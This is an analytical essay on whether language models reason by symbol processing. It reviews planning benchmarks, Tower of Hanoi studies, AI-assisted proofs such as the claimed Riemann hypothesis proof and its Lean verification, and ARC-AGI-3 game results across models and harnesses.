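In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, then made a second version of each by replacing every name with random strings. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their plans. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planner that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

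| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Recognising the disguised problems explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with random strings. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised them, for instance identifying a task of pushing things around a grid as Sokoban, but only in four of the eight domains. Its total fell by seven both in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the other four (from 141 to 134).

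Meaningful names still help. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the terms in Blocksworld, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model attempted every problem, but it produced more malformed or impossible actions. A word such as "stack" indicates what an action does before the model processes its definition, much as Li and Webb's networks did not need to compare tokens when a token always had the same role.

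Some of the loss may be due to the token limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may have been following the rules correctly in those cases.

### Reasoning that varies with subject matter

The argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is true. People reason better when the subject matter supports the logical answer, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same pattern in language models on three tasks, including syllogisms and a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises later work that extended the finding to several rules of propositional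 logic.

An exact symbolic program would show no content effect, so the effect rules out the idea that these models reason by exact symbol processing alone. The models could still use an approximate symbol-like mechanism. People show content effects too, and they can still apply a rule to nonsense words.

Circuit studies suggest how logical reasoning and the influence of beliefs can coexist in a model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that language models learn content-independent ways of reasoning, but that these are entangled with world knowledge. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a three-stage circuit for syllogisms that other attention heads can contaminate with beliefs. Since all heads add to the same residual stream, a logical signal and a belief can both affect the output, and the stronger one determines the answer.

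The size of the effect therefore matters more than its existence. In GPT-5 it seems small, since the model judged nearly every syllogism form correctly in the tests by Dong and colleagues, whatever the terms were. The SemEval contest that produced both of these systems penalises content effects heavily. It divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + *CE*), where *CE* is the content effect, so a system with an accuracy of 90 and a content effect of 10 scores 26. This is a sensible way to reward reasoning that ignores content, but a low score doesn't mean that a model has no content-independent mechanism.

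### A short rule with a very long answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, with a third peg to spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves,

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

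Three disks take 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 moves. Each further disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, but the rule stays the same. The last column below assumes about ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

This makes the puzzle a good test of how long a model can keep applying a rule and tracking the result. A solver who knows the rule never has to choose between moves, so the puzzle is a poor test of whether a model can find a difficult plan.

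### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They increased the size of each puzzle step by step and used a simulator to check every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

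Two other findings surprised the researchers. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt gave them the solution procedure to follow.

Difficulty also didn't follow the length of the answer. In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude made around 100 correct moves before its first mistake. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom, it went wrong after about four moves, even though the three-pair version takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer examples of River Crossing. The puzzle may also be harder because it has no simple rule for choosing the next move, so the solver has to search.

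### Objections and reruns

The first objection was about output length. According to the table above, a solution for 13 disks would need more than 80,000 tokens, so no model with a 64,000-token limit could list it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because they instructed models in the prompt to include the full list of moves in their reasoning as well as in the answer.

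However, the length of the solution can't explain the failures at eight disks, because the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. Random token sampling doesn't explain them either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it did slightly worse, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine.

Critics also pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these too. Including unsolvable puzzles was a serious flaw in the test, but the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

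A third objection was that the models should be allowed to write code. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several of them for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. This shows they could state the rule. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, and the computer performs all 32,767 moves, so the result doesn't address the depth claim.

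Gary Marcus considers the study a serious blow to language models, but he concedes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, that many people also fail with eight disks. Someone who loses their place at move 60 hasn't forgotten the rule, and the same could be true of a model. The essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues that researchers should rule out mundane explanations before they draw sweeping conclusions about reasoning.

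According to The Decoder, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment but split the Tower of Hanoi into smaller tasks, so that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have to write the whole solution at once. The models did fairly well up to seven disks, but their performance still collapsed at eight. The researchers also suggest that models write less when they classify a puzzle as unsolvable, which would explain the drop in effort.

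In one failure reported in *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B got the first 22 of 127 moves right in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It continued, and at move 63 its output marked the puzzle as finished. The model was apparently not tracking the disks' positions correctly.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested whether small errors of this kind could explain the whole collapse. They gave three models the first part of a ten-disk puzzle, with shuffled disk labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. The prompt also contained a complete procedure. For example, to find out which disk moves at step 12, you write 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

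Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli explain this with a formula in which attention is slightly inaccurate, the inaccuracies build up over the length of the task, and the model makes a mistake once they cross a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

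1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A model could therefore use the same method at every length and still show a sudden drop in accuracy. This weakens the second prediction at the start of this section, because such a drop doesn't have to mean that the model has abandoned the rule.

The formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, including multiplication and reversing a list. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so a good fit is only modest evidence about the cause. The formula failed completely for addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It worked again when the prompt forced the model to follow a single procedure.

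Another experiment more directly supports the idea that the model had been looking up the wrong digits. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit in a multiplication with its place in the number, and its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without labels. The labels made each digit's role explicit, which would make such mistakes less likely.

The original study's main finding therefore holds in a narrower form. Reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a simple rule hundreds of times in writing, even when given the rule and enough room to finish. That counts against the depth claim for those models, but it doesn't show that they lacked a symbol-like mechanism or that length has a fixed limit. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, newer models without tools produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced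 one of 1,729. But models did especially well in domains where the same actions repeat, so a very long plan can also come from a short rule.

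## The record in research mathematics

In 2024, a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People translated each problem into the proof language Lean, and a language model then guided a search through possible proof steps. In 2025, several language models reached gold-medal standard. According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, one of them reasoned in ordinary language from start to finish.

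Olympiad problems have known solutions. In 2026, models began to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

| Date | Result | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model |
| 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | A general-purpose language model |
| 8 September 2026 | Fluid equations can blow up under an outside force (Navier–Stokes) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
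| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge and Claude |
| 23 November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can always undo the function. The counterexample fits in a tweet and takes only algebra to check, but finding it was much harder. The essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

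The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s, suggest that models can do more than find single objects such as counterexamples, because the result rules out every possible shortcut for calculating the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand operations. The new proofs show that no comparable method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both companies' proofs were written by AI and come with Lean versions.

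Few people expected progress this fast. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that as late as July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they put it in 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still much later than 2026.

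People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of advanced AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. This weakens another objection, that a list of successes could mislead if AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

### Navier–Stokes and 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

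Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force.

*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work by a single agent. Making that many attempts can compensate for unreliable reasoning. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular step, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents found it would exceed 99.99%. The agents probably divided up the work,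 and their attempts were surely not independent, but we still can't tell from the result how reliably any one of them reasoned.

The human contribution is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months couldn't have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people may have chosen the method, which is probably the part of a proof that depends least on following rules. If OpenAI is right, the agents deserve more of the credit for that choice.

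The written proof is also a poor guide to how the agents reached the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one, according to the summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The theorem is still proved, because the Lean version stands on its own. But a reader can't assume that the written argument is the one Lean checked, let alone a record of the agents' work.

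In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with *f* = 0. This would be a stronger result because the blow-up would occur without an external force. According to Torres, Tao described the proof as readable but incomplete. Buckmaster and Alpöge also released a proof with Matei Coiculescu of blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

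The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a very tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis guarantees, for all *x* of at least 2,657, that

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / 8π

There are 78,498 primes up to one million. The estimate of about 78,628 is off by about 130, and the formula allows an error of up to 550. Mathematicians could already check cases like this one by counting, and the proof covers all the others.

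The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Claude did not find a proof, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

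Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof about three months later. The proof took more than a single prompt. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes a letter saying that Alpöge had secretly planned since student days to work on the problem eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. In Mowshowitz's summary, the letter's timeline of advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

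The proof descends from an argument by Stepanov that settles an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The central trick is to count solutions indirectly. Suppose an equation has *N* solutions, and you can construct a nonzero polynomial of degree *D* that vanishes at each of them with multiplicity *m*. For example, (*x* − 3)² vanishes at 3 with multiplicity 2, because its derivative is zero there as well. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

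*Nm* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. This doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, because they have no derivatives and so no obvious equivalent of multiplicity.

Alpöge thought of combining two approaches from a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. Their substitute for multiplicity was the theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that, for a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, the proof should chain √*X* of these lifts, or 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge describes tens of steps as surprising as this one in the letter, and says that Claude was far ahead near the end.

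In this step, one mathematical object takes the role of another. A symbol-like mechanism might track this kind of correspondence, with objects far more abstract than A and B in a word puzzle. But Alpöge describes what Claude proposed, and that proposal could also have come from learned associations between constructions.

Human expertise seems to have mattered more in the Riemann proof than in other recent results. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, makes this comparison. Torres reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

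### What the Lean check established

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines. No human has read the whole proof, so confidence in the result depends on Lean's check of the code.

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics, worked through all four within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

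| What could go wrong | Why it didn't |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't really the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves a subtly different theorem | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| A bug lets a false proof through | Lean's own checker and several independently written ones accepted the proof |

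The third problem is easy to overlook. If a library changes the definition of a key term, a famous conjecture can become trivially true while its wording stays the same. Two of the checkers guard against the fourth problem with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out hidden gaps, because Lean records any skipped part of a proof as an extra axiom.

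The Lean check doesn't explain the proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a milder comment from Buzzard, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The size of the proof doesn't necessarily support the depth claim. To have an even chance of writing 17 million correct lines without a checker, a model would have to average no more than about one mistake per 25 million lines. But Claude had Lean to check its work, so it could make many mistakes and still finish the proof. The published code contains only what Lean accepted, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed. A proof's length also isn't the same as its composition depth. The code consists of 175,187 modules, many of which may not depend on one another, so the longest chain of dependent steps could be much shorter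 than the line count suggests.

### Why memorised answers can't explain the success

A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, but it can have memorised the known results that the proof uses. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture, although he also thought that no human should get credit for the solution. The Riemann proof apparently draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and combining known results in a new way isn't the same as retrieving an answer.

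A few famous theorems can't show how often a model succeeds, because companies have little reason to announce their failures. A fixed set of new problems is more informative. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several correct answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

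Since the calculations were unpublished, GPT-6 Astra could not have recalled the answers, and repeating the human solutions would have produced some wrong ones. The score is also too high to be luck. With 50 problems, the plausible range for the model's success rate on similar calculations is roughly 89% to nearly 100%. However, the problems were well defined, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth calculating, and it may have memorised standard methods for many of them.

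Together with the theorems, it refutes the view that systems built on language models can't do advanced mathematics. But this doesn't show that the systems do the mathematics by manipulating symbols internally. The Navier–Stokes result also relied on an enormous number of agents, and the Riemann proof relied on Alpöge's guidance and on Lean.

### Four readings of the record

*Internal symbol processing.* Yang and colleagues concluded from their three-stage circuit that abstract reasoning in language models depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training. Circuit studies offer some support for extending this conclusion to single deductive steps. Extending it further, to research mathematics, is a guess, though a natural one, because a long proof fails if the model loses track of what each letter stands for.

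According to the essay on mathematical intelligence, connectionists in the 1980s held that people are good at spotting patterns and bad at logic, so they use written symbols as external tools to turn a hard inference into a series of easy ones. The essay describes its author's experiment teaching volunteers some basic group theory, in which they scored near chance when asked for formal, general rules. Professional mathematicians make mistakes too, and the Jacobian conjecture was notorious for its failed proofs.

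These errors count against an exact symbolic engine in the head, but an approximate one would also make errors. The better argument is that mathematicians have to choose among the steps that formal rules allow, because there are far too many to try them all. The essay quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who held that ideas and experience determine which of many formulas matter. If that is right, handling variables perfectly isn't enough to find a proof, and the sufficiency claim fails.

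The essay also argues that performance at the Olympiad improved because the 2025 system dropped the strict symbolic structure of the 2024 one. The comparison shows that a model can reach gold without searching in Lean, but it is weak evidence that Lean held the earlier system back, because a year of other improvements also separates the two systems.

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation. The 2024 Olympiad system fits this description well, because Lean defined every step it could take. A supporter of this view could add that the Riemann proof is credible only because of a symbolic program. According to the essay, however, such tools are no more part of a model's intelligence than an algebra package is part of a mathematician's.

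Both sides have a point. Lean is part of why the whole system succeeds, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the network. Alpöge writes of the Riemann proof that the two of them "also formalized" their arguments, which suggests that they found at least the main ideas before using Lean. If so, Lean contributed more to the certainty of the result than to its discovery.

*Symbols as a description of the problem.* Griffiths and colleagues find modern networks comparable to people at combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing an open-ended range of new thoughts, and learning from few examples. They hold both to the same standard. People lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses, for instance, so a network that fails on very long inputs isn't necessarily less symbolic than a person. These abilities therefore can't show that either kind of mind runs on symbols.

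Learning from few examples depends on a learner's inductive biases, the assumptions that make it prefer one conclusion to another. Told only that "1, 2 → 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is also valid because it continues along the number line, while another might guess "3, 4 → 3" because it reuses a character from the example. Griffiths and colleagues point to networks that acquired human-like biases by training on many small learning tasks, although researchers once thought such biases had to come from built-in symbols.

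They still see a role for symbols, and explain it with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which describes the problem a system has to solve, and the algorithmic level, which describes how the system solves it. For example, a schoolchild who carries digits from column to column and a language model that rotates numbers around dials both compute *a* + *b*, but by different methods. Similarly, the rules of logic could describe what counts as a proof without describing how a network finds one.

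This is the most cautious of the four views and the hardest to refute, because it is compatible with almost any mechanism. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks might implement a traditional symbol system, or might work so differently that symbols don't help explain them. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, and call for studies of the mechanism to find out where. Their view doesn't conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, and the psychologist Taylor Webb is an author of both papers.

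### Observations that would separate the readings

Proofs of more theorems would be consistent with every explanation of the models' success, so to settle the dispute researchers would have to remove one possible cause at a time. They could switch off the attention heads that track roles and, in a separate test, take away Lean and code execution. They would also need to score bookkeeping mistakes, such as confusing two variables, separately from poor choices of method.

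| Reading | Role-tracking heads switched off | Lean and code removed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal symbol processing | Bookkeeping and choice of method both get much worse | Modest loss |
| External tools for an intuitive system | Some bookkeeping errors, but the choice of method survives | Modest loss while the model can still write out its reasoning |
| Neurosymbolic hybrids | Modest loss while the tools remain | Large loss |
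| Symbols as a description of the problem | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

The results could easily be mixed, in which case the first two readings would each be right about part of the work.

The Riemann proof would be a poor subject for such an experiment, since nobody can rerun months of collaboration under four conditions. Calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval* would be much better. They have definite answers, and at $3 each, running all 50 under four conditions would cost about $600. The companies that own the strongest closed models would have to run the experiment on those models.

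## The record in strategy games and unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, does not tell the player the rules or the goal. A model working on a conjecture, by contrast, starts with the definitions and a clear statement of what would count as a solution. The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, and by November one had scored 100%.

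### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

François Chollet introduced the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, much as a model does with the examples in an ABA puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but often requires several rules in a row. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and 300 in the second. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

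In these static puzzles, the solver has all the information from the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The foundation lists four abilities that the games require:

- exploration, which means finding things out by acting
- modelling, which means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen
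- goal-setting, which means working out what to aim for
- planning and execution, which means finding a series of actions that reaches the goal and changing it when something unexpected happens

Of these, only modelling carries over from the static puzzles. The games also contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so they remove more familiar cues than planning puzzles with renamed actions do. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

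The test has 135 games. The 25 public ones are easier and mainly show what the test is like. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, not just on whether the player wins. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

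(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15.

| Performance in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| All five levels, as efficiently as the human baseline | 100% |
| All five levels, with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Only the first three levels, at the human baseline | 40% |
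| Only the first level, at the human baseline | 6.7% |

A run also ends if the model uses five times the human number of actions on a level. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten people completed each one. The average tester's score was lower, at 48% on the public games, according to an estimate from the game logs in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

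### The rise during 2026

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
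|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's main list of scores, *Results*, gives 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This is almost certainly the score with the adapter, because the standard score is lower. ARC Prize's policy is never to use the public games for its official leaderboard, so all these scores should be for the semi-private set.

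Comparing 0.43% with 100% would therefore be misleading, because the harness changed as well as the model. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 0.43% in spring to 70.3%, and Anthropic's rose from 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, in March) to 81.2%. Even these comparisons aren't exact, because ARC Prize changed its instructions to the models after the spring tests, according to its testing notes for Claude Opus 4.8. But the change in instructions can't plausibly explain such large rises.

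The tests are expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs of $26,098 for the 62.7% score and $18,817 for the 99.9% score. The 99.9% run therefore cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

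GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory was the main obstacle for that model too. On the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning turned off.

### What the spring models got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the public games. AI tools compared each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of failure were common.

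In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but didn't turn that into a rule it could use. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. But it never combined them by turning the container the right way and then dipping it to copy the target pattern. This resembles what Sheng and Fu found in their small Lean models, where combining two rules required components that neither rule needed by itself.

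The second failure was mistaking an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. The models' reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and many others. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted moves testing the wrong ideas.

In the third, a model completed a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. It never recovered from this mistake on the second level, which required it to match shapes and push them.

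The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. The harness may have caused some of these failures, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move could easily keep returning to ideas it had already rejected. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered an important rule at step 227, when the early screens would already have dropped out of its history. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special test mode rather than the runs that produced its official score.

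### Models that solve the puzzles but not the games

Some recent models do well on the static puzzles and very poorly on the games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
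| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The clearest comparison is between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines. They have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2, but Sonnet's score on the games is 28 times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Sonnet on both sets of puzzles but does far worse on the games.

So skill at static puzzles isn't enough for interactive planning, which makes sense because the examples needed to infer the rule are given in a puzzle, while a player has to decide which ones to collect. The player also has to keep using the rule, and one wrong assumption can cause mistakes on every later level. Static skill may still be necessary. Every model on the results page that scored above 30% on the games also scored at least 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, though both scores could reflect how capable a model is overall.

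The gap in ability is probably smaller than the gap in scores, because the scoring formula magnifies differences. Suppose two models play a five-level game, and each stops at the first level it fails. A model that has a 90% chance of completing each level and uses as many actions as the human baseline has an expected score of about 69%. A model that has a 50% chance and uses twice as many actions has an expected score of about 3%. Haiku's 2.82% could therefore mean that it completes a fair number of levels inefficiently, rather than that it can hardly play.

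Memory and the harness could explain part of the gap too. A static puzzle uses grids of at most 900 cells and needs one answer, while a game can produce hundreds of much larger screens. The results page doesn't list the harness for each score, so some models may have had better harnesses than others. But the better settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Tripling Haiku's score would raise it to about 8%, still far below Sonnet's.

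Training is harder to rule out. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies have, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 no longer require much adaptation. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. If the foundation is right, a score of 96.5% may partly reflect practice, and the gap would be weaker evidence about abstraction in general.

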